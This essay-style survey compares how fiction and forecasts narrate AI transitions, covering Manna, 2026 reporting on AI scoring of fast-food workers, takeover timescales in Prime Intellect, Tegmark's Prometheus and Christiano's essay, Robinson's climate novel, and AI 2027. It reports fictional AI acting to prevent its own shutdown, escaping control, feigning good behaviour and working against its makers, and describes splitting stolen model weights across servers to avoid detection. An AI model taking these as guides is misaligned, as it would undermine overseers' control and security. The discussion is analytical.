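Brain gives no hint of how Renson persuaded a billion people to pay for a society that nobody had seen. Burt points out that billions of people at the turn of the century lived on a dollar or two a day. For them, one share would have cost at least 500 days' income, so most of the buyers must have been better off. The plan also works only if people buy a share of the machines while they still have wages. That is a sensible response to the danger Brain describes, but the robots that would make the shares valuable hardly existed when people had to buy.

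Brain covers political consent to the merger in a single sentence, and doesn't give the terms or mention any opposition. Australia had about 20 million people in 2003, so merging with a billion shareholders would have made its citizens a small minority in their own country. They might have agreed if the project was already making its members rich.

Because of these omissions, readers can learn different things from the two halves. An employer or a union official could see several places to intervene in the American chapters, such as banning the exchange of work records. The Australian chapters describe a goal and the price of joining. Jacob gets in because his father had foresight and $2,000 to spare, so he inherits his place in a society that has abolished ownership. The United States does not improve, and Brain never returns to the people still in its dormitories. Both societies exist at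 the same time, so they are not alternative outcomes of one decision.

### How readers have judged the two halves

Karl Widerquist (2014), in *Review of Marshall Brain, “Manna”*, read the book as an argument for basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He thought the warning in the American half mattered most to supporters of that policy. He was more doubtful about Australia, where the characters willingly give "a centralized, impersonal computer system" great power over their lives and bodies. Widerquist wrote that Brain ignores the possibility of misuse, but that some readers will fear it. Brain does raise the danger once, when Jacob asks about zombies, but Linda's reassurance is so thin that the criticism still holds.

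Mr. Roboto (2008), in a review titled *Manna*, called the story surprisingly good but wished it had continued long enough to show whether the American network would try to take over Jacob's paradise. In another review, *Manna* (2014), a reader liked the treatment of unemployment but thought such a large co-operative might be difficult to set up.

*Straight out of Manna* (2006), a post on the Robotic Nation blog, compared the restaurant chapters' passage about Burger-G's managers with a news report on the Dutch sociologist Chris Snijders. Snijders had concluded that computer models generally make routine management decisions better than managers do, and had challenged companies to test their staff against his models.

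### Headsets and scores in 2026

Brain's early text, which survives in a repost, dates the first installation to 17 May 2010 and has nearly every large employer of minimum-wage workers using such software by about 2014. The version now on his website gives no years. If the 2010 and 2014 dates count as a forecast, they were far too early.

*Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026), an Associated Press report from February, says Burger King was trying out a voice assistant called Patty in 500 US restaurants. Patty tells workers how to make menu items and alerts managers when a drink machine runs low. Customers can scan a code to report a messy bathroom, much as Burger-G's customers press a button. Inc.'s *Burger King’s New AI Assistant Is Designed to Be Helpful* adds that the system connects to the tills, kitchen equipment and stock records, and can suggest who might cover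 a shift.

Patty can also detect when employees say words such as "please" and "thank you". According to Inc., pilot restaurants used this to produce "friendliness scores". Burger King told the Associated Press that the feature was for coaching and "not about scoring individuals". Both accounts could be true if the scores describe whole teams. Either way, Patty leaves people more control than Manna does. Workers can ask it questions and tell it to take an item off the menu, and the managers still have their jobs.

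Some delivery drivers work under a system closer to version 4.0. Waite (2026), in *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move*, interviewed Corrin Kearney, who drives for a Domino's in North Texas. An app from Drivosity scores each trip from 0 to 100 for speed, braking and cornering, and the store displays the results on a leaderboard. Kearney said managers write up drivers who score below 85 and that the system eventually locks them out. Braking hard to avoid a crash can lower the score. Drivosity also sells a feature that times how fast employees walk between the store and the car, similar to the timing Brain imagined in a supermarket. Domino's and Drivosity did not respond to Waite's requests for comment.

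Other chains use similar tools. *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a system that Yum Brands, the owner of KFC and Taco Bell, uses to track spills and efficiency in the kitchen. Individual scores can affect scheduling and job security as well as discipline, according to QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026), which summarises the reporting by Waite's news outlet.

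Jacob's early relief also has a counterpart at Taco Bell. AI takes orders at more than 890 of its drive-throughs, and the company says workers there quit less often because they no longer have to take every order over a headset, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026). That is good evidence that some automation makes the job more bearable, but it doesn't show how many of those jobs will remain. McDonald's plans to introduce a system in the United States from 2027 that takes orders, tracks stock and checks bags. The company expects the system to free at least 50 hours of labour per restaurant each week, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). Managers could use that time to improve service or cut a little more than one full-time job there.

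The biggest difference from the novel is that a driver locked out of the Domino's system, as Waite describes, can still apply elsewhere. In *Manna*, workers lose their bargaining power when employers pool their records. Drivosity sells its software to both Domino's and Papa John's, so sharing scores between the chains may be technically feasible. American politicians have also reacted sooner than Brain imagined. By July 2026, state legislatures were trying to curb abuses of AI monitoring at work (Arria, 2026, *AI Is Turbocharging Bosses’ Efforts to Spy on Their Workers*).

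## Takeover in hours, years or decades: how the choice of timescale shapes the story (1994–2025)

In *Manna*, several decades pass between Jacob's first shift with a headset and his life in a dormitory, while other writers have imagined people losing control to machines in a single afternoon. The speed a writer chooses largely determines who can take part in the story, because institutions such as parliaments can't respond to a takeover that is over before they next meet.

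Five works cover most of the range. In Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel he wrote in 1994 and put online in 2002, a computer gains control of the physical world in one afternoon. Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is a short story about a takeover within days. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) has its timescale in the title. The physicist Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a tale about a secretive group called the Omega Team. The tale, which Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*, begins on a Friday morning and ends with a world government an unstated number of years later. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives no dates in *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay about a loss of control so gradual that people may never agree it has happened.

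### Sudden jumps or continuous growth

The main argument for a sudden jump is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one. Tegmark's Omega Team accepts this argument, so it trains its system, Prometheus, to program AI before the system is good at much else. At nine in the morning, Prometheus is slightly worse at programming AI than its makers but far faster. By two in the afternoon, its fifth version has well exceeded every target they set.

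How fast this process runs depends on whether improvements become easier or harder to find. Suppose the first redesign takes an hour, and each one adds the same amount of ability. If every redesign takes half as long as the one before, any number of them will fit into two hours. If every redesign takes twice as long, the first ten take about six weeks and the next ten about 120 years. Good's argument shows that the loop could exist, but not which of these patterns it would follow.

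People who expect continuous growth reply that many AI systems will be useful for AI research before one is brilliant at it. Companies will already be selling and relying on those earlier systems, so governments and the economy will have begun to change before the strongest one arrives. Research also needs chips, factories and experiments, which faster thinking does not supply.

Tegmark accepts part of this. Prometheus rewrites its software in hours, but better computer hardware takes up to two years, because human engineers have to learn the new techniques and build the machines. Williams removes the obstacle by inventing a physical effect with almost no limits. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay on the novel, he wrote that a real singularity would probably level off well below the power he gave his computer, because any intelligence is limited to what is physically possible.

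Continuous growth can still be fast. An ability that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year without any jump, while one that doubles every two years takes eight years to grow as much. The fast takeoff in *AI 2027* also happens step by step.

The dispute was still open in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues listed the speed of capability gain as one of three main questions that divide forecasters, along with whether current methods can reach general human ability and how quickly AI will spread through the economy. They thought the most relevant early sign of rapid gains or a possible jump was how much AI speeds up AI research. They argued that planners who had assumed a long timeline would have to reconsider if AI came to do more than half of that research. AI companies have the best data on this, but competition gives them a reason to keep it private.

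A writer can therefore defend either pace, and the choice affects where the story takes place. Christiano assumes that many organisations are already using AI when things go wrong. He writes that if takeoff were fast enough, the same basic problems would occur inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) similarly expect either a longer period in which catastrophes are possible or a severe danger that emerges suddenly, depending on how takeoff goes.

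### How much government fits into a transition

The table below shows how many of each kind of ordinary public event could run from start to finish, one after another, in transitions of four lengths. It assumes 25 years for a generation, 13 years for school from kindergarten to graduation, and 5 years for a major treaty. The treaty figure is a round number, since some negotiations are much shorter and others much longer. Where the table gives two numbers, the count depends on the starting date.

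| Length of the transition | US presidential elections | Annual budgets | Treaty negotiations | School careers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two years | 0 or 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifteen years | 3 or 4 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Three generations (75 years) | 18 or 19 | 75 | 15 | 5 |

A story set in a single day can't include anything in the first row unless that day is election day or the day a budget passes. The president is whoever is in office that morning, and voters can only be bystanders.

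Half of all possible two-year periods contain no presidential election, so one administration may handle the whole of a two-year crisis. Legislators have time to fund a response and correct it once, but diplomats who begin talks on the first day are still negotiating at the end.

Fifteen years is long enough for voters to remove a government over its AI policy and then judge the next one. Countries could sign three treaties in that time, each fixing faults in the last. A novelist could follow one child from kindergarten to graduation and show the disappearance of the jobs her teachers prepared her for.

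Over 75 years, almost nobody who holds office at the start will be alive at the end. A story with one chapter per presidential term would need about nineteen chapters.

These counts are for ordinary procedure. Governments can move faster in an emergency, and they can prepare rules in advance that take effect immediately. But much official monitoring still runs on a fixed schedule. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s, annual assessments will come too slowly to inform decisions. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time, closer to the way quantitative traders track markets.

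### One afternoon, after the politics is over

Lawrence, the inventor in Williams's novel, builds the computer Prime Intellect at a chip company. The company's managers and two military men want him to adapt it for military use. He refuses, and the company decides to close the project within two months. Prime Intellect looks for a discovery valuable enough to save itself and his job, and in less than a minute it finds a way to move matter at will. Soon afterwards it makes itself nearly ten times as powerful in about twenty minutes.

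In the short time when he can still act, Lawrence first dictates three new rules. The machine accepts that it must not alter people without their permission or read their minds to predict what they will do. It rejects a ban on changing people's surroundings without permission, because it is already trying to save a dying woman in a nearby hospital. Lawrence, stunned and alone, has a few minutes to settle these constitutional questions. He could still cut the power at the circuit breakers in the basement, and he thinks this has a good chance of working, but he cannot bring himself to destroy what he has made.

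The military men and the company's managers spend those same minutes arguing. The company's president warns that pulling the plug would probably destroy the new technology too. By the time one of the officers orders a nuclear strike on the site, Prime Intellect has made the world's nuclear weapons harmless. The two men then ask the machine to send them to the White House to report what they have seen, so the president of the United States, who would be a lead character in a slower version, learns of these events only afterwards.

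Williams's characters suit the story's fast pace. A military officer can call for an air strike at once, and a hospital has a team ready to treat a stopped heart. No legislature or court appears in the chapter, since none could act that quickly.

A quick transition also leaves most of the book for the world that follows. Three of the eight chapter titles in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* begin with "After". Caroline, the woman from the hospital, becomes immortal and, according to Williams's jacket copy, can have anything she wants "except the sense that her life has meaning".

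Branwen uses elapsed time as section headings, starting with "1 Second" and later reaching "1 Day". The story begins with a single researcher at work, when it is already too late for governments to act. According to *Clippy²*, a forum post introducing the story, an earlier AI accident has alerted people to the danger and an international group has adopted rules to prevent another. Competition keeps the research going anyway. Another writer could have written a novel about the talks that produced those rules, with characters who wanted stricter ones and companies that objected.

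Leaving out politics also changes who seems to be at fault. In his essay, Williams fairly blames Lawrence, who lets the machine out of control "at a point when he might have stopped it". But readers who see only one man beside the circuit breakers may conclude that the world needs more responsible inventors, and never ask why a private company could build such a machine without anyone else's consent.

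### Two years, and then no more dates

The events in Tegmark's story are spaced further apart as it goes on. He gives the time of day for Prometheus's first redesigns, and by Sunday night the team is watching a film the system has made. Within three months the team's media company earns more than $100 million a day, and within two years its engineers have the best computer hardware in the world. Tegmark gives no dates for what follows, in which nation after nation elects parties with the same programme and an alliance of companies gradually takes over the work of governments. Most democracies hold national elections every four or five years, so this part probably lasts longer than everything before it, but Tegmark covers it in a few paragraphs.

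None of the Omegas has a name. The clearest human decision in the tale comes early, when a cybersecurity specialist persuades her colleagues to give up a very profitable plan because she thinks the system might escape their control. The characters outside the team include journalists, voters, laid-off workers and rival businesses, who have years to act but do not know that Prometheus exists.

Secrecy therefore has much the same effect here as speed has in Williams's novel. Powerful people resist, but change comes too fast for them to coordinate, and they cannot agree on what to demand. Elections still take place, and most voters say their lives are improving, but Prometheus has chosen the candidates. At the end, a single power runs the planet, and Tegmark asks what the team plans to do with it. The team's freedom to choose may not last. In *Prometheus Wired*, a review of *Life 3.0*, Impett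 notes that Tegmark thinks Prometheus would sooner or later break free.

The timescale in Clymer's title is also two years. That suits a story about a few powerful people, because a president and the head of an AI company have time to meet repeatedly, see new evidence and change their minds, but not to wait for a treaty or, in many cases, the next election. Writers at this scale have little reason to show families or schools, which would barely have begun to adapt, so readers may see every argument in the president's office without learning how anyone else lives.

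### Decades without a turning point

Christiano's essay includes most of the institutions missing from the afternoon Williams describes. Companies, investors, police forces, lawmakers and armies all continue to operate. Christiano's argument begins with the difference between what people want and what they can easily measure. A police force judged on the number of reported crimes can lower that number by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. He expects AI to widen this gap because it can try an enormous number of strategies and keep whichever ones improve the measured result.

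For a while, people notice the problem and choose better measures. As the system grows more complex, they need AI to help correct it, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Some countries may try to slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree in good faith about whether life is getting better, partly because many of them are getting richer. In the end, present human values are only one of many forces shaping the future, and not an especially strong one.

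Christiano does not say how long this takes, though he writes that he would be frightened even if there were several years. The process could belong in the table's fifteen-year row or last longer. Unlike Lawrence, his officials have plenty of time, but no single event shows them that they must use it. This is hard to write as a novel, because a novelist needs a scene in which someone could have acted otherwise. It may also be closer to how societies usually go wrong, since the people in charge can defend each step at the time they take it.

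A gradual decline can still end quickly. In the second half of the essay, Christiano describes automated systems that behave well only while it benefits them. During a war or a natural disaster, many could fail together, leaving people no chance to recover. The change could also come without violence, when military leaders give an order and find that nothing happens. If officials handle every small failure well, they may never get the medium-sized warning that would have prompted a larger response. Christiano adds that any precise picture of the catastrophe is very unlikely to be right. The slow part of his account does not depend on one, so it is easier to defend as a forecast than a plot with named machines and dates.

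In stories that span generations, policy tends to become part of the background, as it does in *Accelerando* and the American half of *Manna*. Seventy-five years could include fifteen treaties, but few readers would want to follow them all, so it is easier to present the results as conditions the characters were born into. This makes it harder for readers to remember that somebody chose those conditions. A writer can keep such choices in view over decades by giving officials a continuing part in the story, as Kim Stanley Robinson does with the staff of an international ministry.

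## The Ministry for the Future (2020): a climate novel as a model for narrating a long transition

*The Ministry for the Future* is a novel by the American science fiction writer Kim Stanley Robinson, in which officials, bankers, scientists and saboteurs bring climate change under control between 2025 and 2053. AI plays only a small part in it. But Robinson writes at length about the institutions that Stross and Brain mostly leave out, and he gives them 28 years to work. That period includes seven US presidential elections, and the annual UN climate conferences run from the 29th to the 58th.

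### A small office and a heatwave

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments pledged to hold global warming well below 2°C. In the novel, they fall behind and set up a new UN body to help carry out the agreement. The body opens in Zurich in 2025 with a small budget and no power to enforce anything. Its job is to defend future generations and living things that cannot speak for themselves, so people call it the ministry for the future. Mary Murphy, a former Irish foreign minister, runs it.

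The first chapter takes place in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, where heat and humidity rise too high for a healthy human body to cool itself. Twenty million people die. Frank May, a foreign aid worker, survives but never gets over it. Indian voters elect a new government, which closes coal plants, reorganises farming and, without waiting for other countries to agree, sprays particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight.

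Over the following decades people try many remedies. Engineers pump water from under Antarctic glaciers to slow their slide into the sea, Californians create protected wildlife corridors, and the ministry launches YourLock, a social network that its users own. Many of these efforts help a little and some fail. Near the end, an unnamed narrator calls the result "success made of failures".

### How the central banks come to pay for carbon

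Robinson follows the carbon coin more closely than any other policy in the novel. It is a digital currency that central banks pay to anyone who can prove they have kept carbon out of the atmosphere. Unlike a carbon tax, which punishes people for burning fuel, it rewards them for leaving it in the ground. Robinson took the idea from a real proposal by Delton Chen and others. In Hamner's *Odd Couples, Carbon Coins, and Narrative Scopes* (2020), an interview, he pointed out that central banks had created between five and eight trillion dollars after the 2008 financial crisis without ruining trust in money. He wanted such new money to be spent first on cutting emissions.

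Mary's staff develop the plan, and she presents it to the heads of the central banks. They refuse, saying that their job is to keep money stable and that the climate is someone else's responsibility. Their answer is believable because their powers come from narrowly written laws. Mary has no authority to overrule them.

*Capitalist Realism is Dead. Long Live Utopian Realism!* (Monticelli and Frantzen, 2025) links the new economic policies to a crash in 2034, when people around the world agree to stop paying their debts. The central bankers' duty to protect the financial system then becomes a reason to act. Saboteurs have also made it dangerous to run ships and planes on fossil fuel, so the old investments look less safe. Several of the most powerful central banks eventually back the coin.

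Monticelli and Frantzen, a sociologist and a literary scholar, explain this with an idea from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. He thought reforms last longer when they also solve a problem for powerful groups, who then have less reason to reverse them. The carbon coin fits this idea because it gives the banks a larger role and pays oil states to leave oil unsold.

Much later in the book, a farmer's wife describes how she and her husband restored a patch of baked earth by planting trees and perennials. A team from the district office measures the carbon in the soil and pays them 23 coins. The coins are worth 70,000 in their own currency, more than the household spends in a year. Readers have now seen the policy as a staff proposal, a rejected request and a payment to a family.

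### One hundred and six chapters

The book has 106 chapters, some no longer than a paragraph. Shields (2025), in *From Climate Model to Climate Fiction*, sorts them into five kinds. Some follow Mary or Frank. Around thirty have a group as narrator, such as refugees or scientists in Antarctica, who say "we" and often don't explain who they are. Others report world events as a historian would, or lecture the reader on subjects such as ideology and monetary theory. In a handful, the narrator is a thing, such as the sun, a carbon atom or the market, and the reader has to guess what is talking. One chapter consists of hurried notes from a meeting about the monsoon.

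Robinson told Hamner that his great discovery while planning the book was the eyewitness account. He had read about a dozen collections of them. In Lykkeberg's *To Capture the Present Moment* (2025), he explained that witnesses usually speak years afterwards, tell the story quickly, and judge both the event and their own lives since, without building a scene as a novelist does. He estimated that the novel has about twenty such accounts.

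Eyewitness accounts suit a long transition because they can cover a lot in a few pages. Robinson likes to compare how fast novels move. One spends 200 pages on about two minutes of a man's drowning, while another covers some 75 billion years in the same space. *The Ministry for the Future* runs to 563 pages, or roughly 20 for each year, which is too few to give every event a full scene with dialogue. A witness can recount a flood, a strike or ten years in a refugee camp in three pages, and the scenes between Mary and Frank give the reader familiar characters to return to.

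Using many narrators also makes more people seem responsible for events. A single hero has to be present at every important moment, so readers come to believe that the hero caused most of them. Mary never meets the farmers and doesn't know what most of the other narrators are doing. The reader sees more of the transition than any character does, and hears from many of the people it hurts, but few of these witnesses stay long enough for the reader to care about them as people.

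Characters keep mentioning the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which ties the novel's pieces together. Shields plotted the figures on a graph. They rise from 447 parts per million in early 2030 to about 463 in 2036 and then to 475, before falling to 451. At first they stay close to a projection that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published in 2012. Stross used computing power per gram of the solar system in a similar way, but his figure only goes up. Shields compares the rise and fall of Robinson's figure to the rising action, climax and falling action of a tragedy, except that the characters escape their fate.

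### Killing, sabotage and what Mary knows

Much of the change in the novel follows violence. After the heatwave, a group called the Children of Kali begins killing people it holds responsible. In 2034, small drones bring down sixty passenger jets within hours, killing thousands of people. Many of the jets are private or business planes. Other attackers sink ships, and kidnappers hold the guests at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

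Frank wants to join the Children of Kali, but they reject him. One night he abducts Mary on her way home and tells her that her ministry isn't doing enough. She is furious and frightened, but she can't answer him. Afterwards she decides that the ministry needs a secret section for work it cannot admit to, and Badim Bahadur, her chief of staff, tells her that it already has one.

Robinson never reveals what this "black wing" did. He told Lykkeberg that he hid it so that the reader would have to decide what to authorise. He doesn't advocate political violence, and he told Hamner that if comfortable people like him called for it, poorer people would go to prison or die. He also said that if he had read Andreas Malm's *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* in time, he would have added chapters distinguishing sabotage, which he thinks can be right, from murder, which he thinks is never right.

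The secrecy works well as a moral test, but it weakens the book as an account of how change happens. Monticelli and Frantzen consider the attacks a small part of the plot, but one that sets off much of the rest. Todd Tucker, who wrote about the novel for a 2021 seminar on the blog Crooked Timber, asked Robinson how much the strategy depends on them. Readers can't tell from the novel, because Robinson never shows the bankers, the voters or the airlines making the same choices without the threat. They could finish it believing either that the carbon coin succeeded because it was a good idea at the right time, or that people had to die before it could succeed.

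### Utopia with no last stage

Robinson calls himself a utopian writer, but he does not mean that he designs perfect societies. A character in his earlier novel *Pacific Edge* (1990) decides that utopia is the never-ending process of making a better world. Robinson similarly told Hamner that he wanted *The Ministry for the Future* to be a future history that felt real and still came out as a "best case scenario", and that he concluded even the best case would be "a giant mess".

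Robinson talks about real politics in the same way. In an interview with Sam Matey (2026), he described the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil as a utopian space that appears for two weeks each year and then vanishes. He said "The game has been won. It's just not over yet" about clean energy, which had become cheaper than fossil fuel.

The novel's ending follows from this view. Just after the 58th climate conference, delegates announce that the world has reached a turning point. Billions of people join a ceremony for the Earth at the same moment. By the last scene, Frank has died of a brain tumour and Mary has retired. She walks through Zurich during carnival with a new companion, thinking that people will keep going because they never really come to the end.

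The novel ends with a modest victory: carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is falling, though at 451 parts per million it is still above the level when the book came out, about 414. Robinson hints at a new order, with worker-owned co-operatives, publicly controlled finance and more room for wild animals, but he never gives a tour like the one Jacob gets in *Manna*. Readers don't learn who governs the world in 2053, how much of capitalism is left, or what an ordinary job pays. If utopia is a process, he has no finished society to describe. That position is consistent, but it is also convenient, because readers can't find fault with arrangements he leaves out.

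### Two scholarly defences

Shields thinks the novel's form can affect how people act. He borrows the term "operative literature" from the Soviet writer Sergei Tretyakov and the German critic Walter Benjamin, who used it in the 1920s and 1930s for writing that tries to intervene in events as well as depict them. Shields starts from the fact that a frightening climate projection can succeed by turning out wrong, if it persuades people to cut emissions. He argues that Robinson's plot works similarly, by making a possible future vivid enough for readers to want to prevent it, and that the many narrators push readers to assemble a picture of something too large for any one person to see.

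Shields argues about what the form is suited to do, but he offers no experiments to test whether it changes what readers do. His point about projections does apply to any forecast that people might act on, including forecasts about AI. If a warning leads people to prevent the outcome it predicts, the forecast will look mistaken.

Monticelli and Frantzen call the novel "utopian realism", in contrast to "capitalist realism", the critic Mark Fisher's name for the feeling that no alternative to capitalism is imaginable. A utopian realist starts from existing banks, governments and companies and tries to show a route to something better. The label fits Robinson's view of science fiction, which he called "the realism of our time" in D'Alton's *How science fiction can shape the future* (2024). Monticelli and Frantzen admit that the novel's transformation is imperfect and full of contradictions,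 and that other writers have dealt more thoroughly with race and inequality.

### What critics doubt

The harshest review, Current Affairs' *The Ministry for the Future, or Do Authors Dream of Electric Jeeps?*, complains that Robinson repeatedly fails to explain how the changes he describes would happen. In the novel, a co-operative network called YourLock replaces the commercial ones and makes its users feel like citizens of the planet, though the existing internet has often divided people. The reviewer asks who would govern a co-operative with billions of members and who would pay for its data centres. The reviewer also doubts that the United States would ever let the carbon coin make Arabia one of the world's richest countries almost at once, as it does in the novel.

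Tucker noticed the same thing but minded it less. He described the book as a world where "all veto points and resource constraints melt away", and found that a relief after years of policy work in which very little changed. In his view, Robinson plans like an organiser, choosing the outcome and then working back through the events needed to reach it. This explains why the links between events seem forced, since a writer who works backwards is sure to reach the ending even if some of the steps are unlikely. The criticism applies less to the carbon coin than to YourLock, because Robinson shows people refusing the coin and then shows what changes their minds.

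Tucker wondered who would receive the coin for leaving coal in the ground, since any number of people could claim credit for not burning the same lump. Paying the mine's owner would solve that, but owners could then claim payment for coal they were never going to dig. The Current Affairs reviewer cites eleven chemical companies in China that captured their emissions while they received subsidies and stopped when the subsidies ended. But the payments worked while they lasted, and a central bank can keep paying longer than most funders, though perhaps not without causing inflation.

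Some critics also complain that Robinson trusts experts too much. The Current Affairs reviewer thinks the book tells a favourite story of international professionals, in which a plucky bureaucrat finds the right mix of incentives. In the same Crooked Timber seminar, collected as Morton, Green and colleagues' *The Ministry of the Future* (2021), Jessica Green called her essay *Can the World's Bankers Really Save the Climate?* Robinson replies in the interview with Hamner that governments make the rules for banks and own the central ones, which is why bankers work so hard to influence politicians. Monticelli and Frantzen add that he gives plenty of credit to grassroots groups, though one of the main places he does so is a four-page list of organisations, whereas he writes scenes for the bankers.

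Many readers also find the book hard to get through. David Roberts, who used to write about energy for Vox, called it "a bunch of position papers & blog posts & white papers, lightly fictionalized", and said he already knew it all. Tucker is also a policy specialist but enjoyed the lectures, so prior knowledge can't fully explain Roberts's reaction. The Kirkus reviewer thought the book lacked narrative drive. Robinson told Lykkeberg that he mixed so many forms to make a grim subject fun, because readers start each chapter not knowing what kind of text it will be. The Current Affairs reviewer's criticism of the dialogue is more convincing, since characters with very different backgrounds tend to explain things to one another in the same voice.

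### From carbon to AI

Robinson can organise 28 years around one number because scientists agree on what to count. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, so an official can record emissions from a farm and a coal mine in the same accounts. People who follow AI can measure the number of computer chips, test scores or the speed of research, but they have no unit for danger. A more capable system might be safer or much more dangerous than a weaker one, depending on its goals. A ministry for AI could pay a company to switch off its chips, but it could not pay a set amount for each unit of misalignment removed.

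Climate negotiators also have a target, because governments have all agreed to a limit on warming, even though they argue over who should pay. There is no comparable agreement on how capable AI should be allowed to become, and some of the people building it want no limit.

Both climate change and advanced AI had early warnings. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, 35 years before the heatwave in the novel, and I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion even before that report. But AI has lacked a body of evidence that most governments accept, and in a fast takeoff they would have little time to assemble one.

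Robinson's plot also relies on people surviving their mistakes. Mary expects history to go "lose, lose, lose, lose, lose, lose, win". Each loss in the novel kills people and species, but the ministry can try again the next year. If humans lost control of a misaligned superintelligence, they might not get another chance. Unlike carbon dioxide, a capable AI could also learn about a policy and look for ways around it.

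Robinson tends to treat AI as a tool that people use well or badly. In the novel, the ministry's staff discuss using it to plan production better than markets do. In the Centre for Future Generations' *The future, accelerated*, recorded in 2024, he suggested that AI could help citizens write policy proposals, and warned that those in power could corrupt the process. Speaking to the podcaster Joel McKinnon, he guessed that AI programs talk about taking over the world because they have learned from so many stories and editorials about it. That could explain what a chatbot says when asked about its plans, but it doesn't show what a system would do if its training had given it goals of its own.

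Robinson took a firmer position when discussing *Aurora* (2015), a novel narrated mostly by the AI that runs a starship. e-flux's *Kim Stanley Robinson on AI and the future of history* quotes him as saying that humans will remain "the responsible parties when it comes to history". This is plainly true in a climate novel, because only people can decide to stop burning coal, but it is the point in dispute in a story about superintelligence.

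Several of his techniques would still work for AI. A novelist could follow one rule, such as a limit on sharing workers' records, from a civil servant's draft through a company's refusal to its effect on somebody's job. The transition would have to last years, as it does in *AI 2040: Plan A*, where governments deliberately lengthen it. The riddles could help with Vinge's problem of writing a mind greater than the author's. When the sun narrates a page of *The Ministry for the Future*, Robinson gives it a few short sentences and makes it indifferent to the people it keeps alive. He doesn't pretend to know how a star would think, and a novelist could write a superintelligence the same way, without inventing its reasoning.

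The eyewitness account is harder to adapt to fiction about AI. It suits the subject in one respect, since office workers, soldiers and programmers would each see a small part of what was happening. But Robinson's witnesses usually look back from years later, so the reader knows from the start that someone survived.

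## AI 2027: how a forecast was written as a story (2021–2025)

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, starts from the present and writes forward one period at a time, without deciding in advance how the story will end. Kim Stanley Robinson, by contrast, chose a good outcome and worked back to the events that would produce it. Kokotajlo first tried his method in a blog post in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

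### One year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for a workshop while he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued in the same way to 2026. He observed that reality "proceeds from past to future", whereas most authors arrange a story to reach an ending they already have in mind.

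The post has no characters and reads like a chronicle. In 2023, companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model, and excitement about AI is intense. The excitement fades in 2024, while the United States and China fight over computer chips. In 2025, developers lose interest in making models bigger and instead let them work longer before answering, using many-step arrangements that Kokotajlo called bureaucracies. By 2026, AI assistants are finally useful, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots. The post ends with people arguing over whether the chatbots have the feelings they describe.

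Writing a forecast as a story makes an author answer questions that would never come up in a list of predictions. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he thought about how chatbots would describe themselves only when he reached that part of the story. But an early mistake affects every later year. Kokotajlo also admitted that he had sometimes kept an event he found implausible because he couldn't think of a better one.

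He had meant to continue until "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." but published the first five years to get comments and never finished the rest. In a later comment under the post, he said that AI takes over in his draft of 2027, which he had found difficult and confusing to write. The trends he was extending led to a takeover, though he hadn't set out to write about one. He suspected that many readers who expected AI to take decades had found the post reasonable without noticing how close it came to a takeover.

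### Drafts, games and supplements

Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, then founded the AI Futures Project. He wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster, and two younger researchers, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They used much the same method as in 2021. The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued until it reached an ending. Then it threw the draft away and started again, a process it repeated "many times", according to the PDF edition.

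The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI policy and technical AI work. When an author writes alone, all the characters do what the plot requires. The games helped with this problem because someone playing the president or a rival company has no reason to follow the plot.

The story's estimates come from five research supplements, which cover when AI will automate coding, how fast it will improve after that, how much computing power companies will have, how well they can protect their models, and what goals the models might develop. Scott Alexander rewrote the story, and the team said that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours".

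The finished work is a fast-moving story, qualified by boxes and long notes. The *Footnotes* show how often the team had to choose one possibility among several. For example, the story specifies the type of contract between the Pentagon and the AI company, though the team was "not at all confident" about it. More importantly, the company catches its AI working against it, though the team wrote in the notes that it was very plausible nobody would notice. The plot depends on this discovery, because otherwise nobody would have a decision to make at the branch point.

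### From Agent-1 to the committee

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors. In late 2025 it trains Agent-1, using about 200 times as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. OpenBrain concentrates on making Agent-1 good at AI research, so that each system can help build the next. China has only about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI. In mid-2026 China's leader starts to merge the country's AI research into one effort under a company called DeepCent, with an enormous data centre at a nuclear power plant.

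By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2. Its safety team finds that if the system escaped, it might be able to copy itself onto other servers and survive there. The company keeps Agent-2 secret, but Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years, and in February they steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. AI 2027 describes the theft in detail. The file is about three terabytes, so the thieves take roughly 4 percent of it from each of 25 servers. Each piece leaves in a couple of minutes without causing a suspicious jump in traffic, and the whole theft takes less than two hours. The US president orders cyberattacks in retaliation, which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

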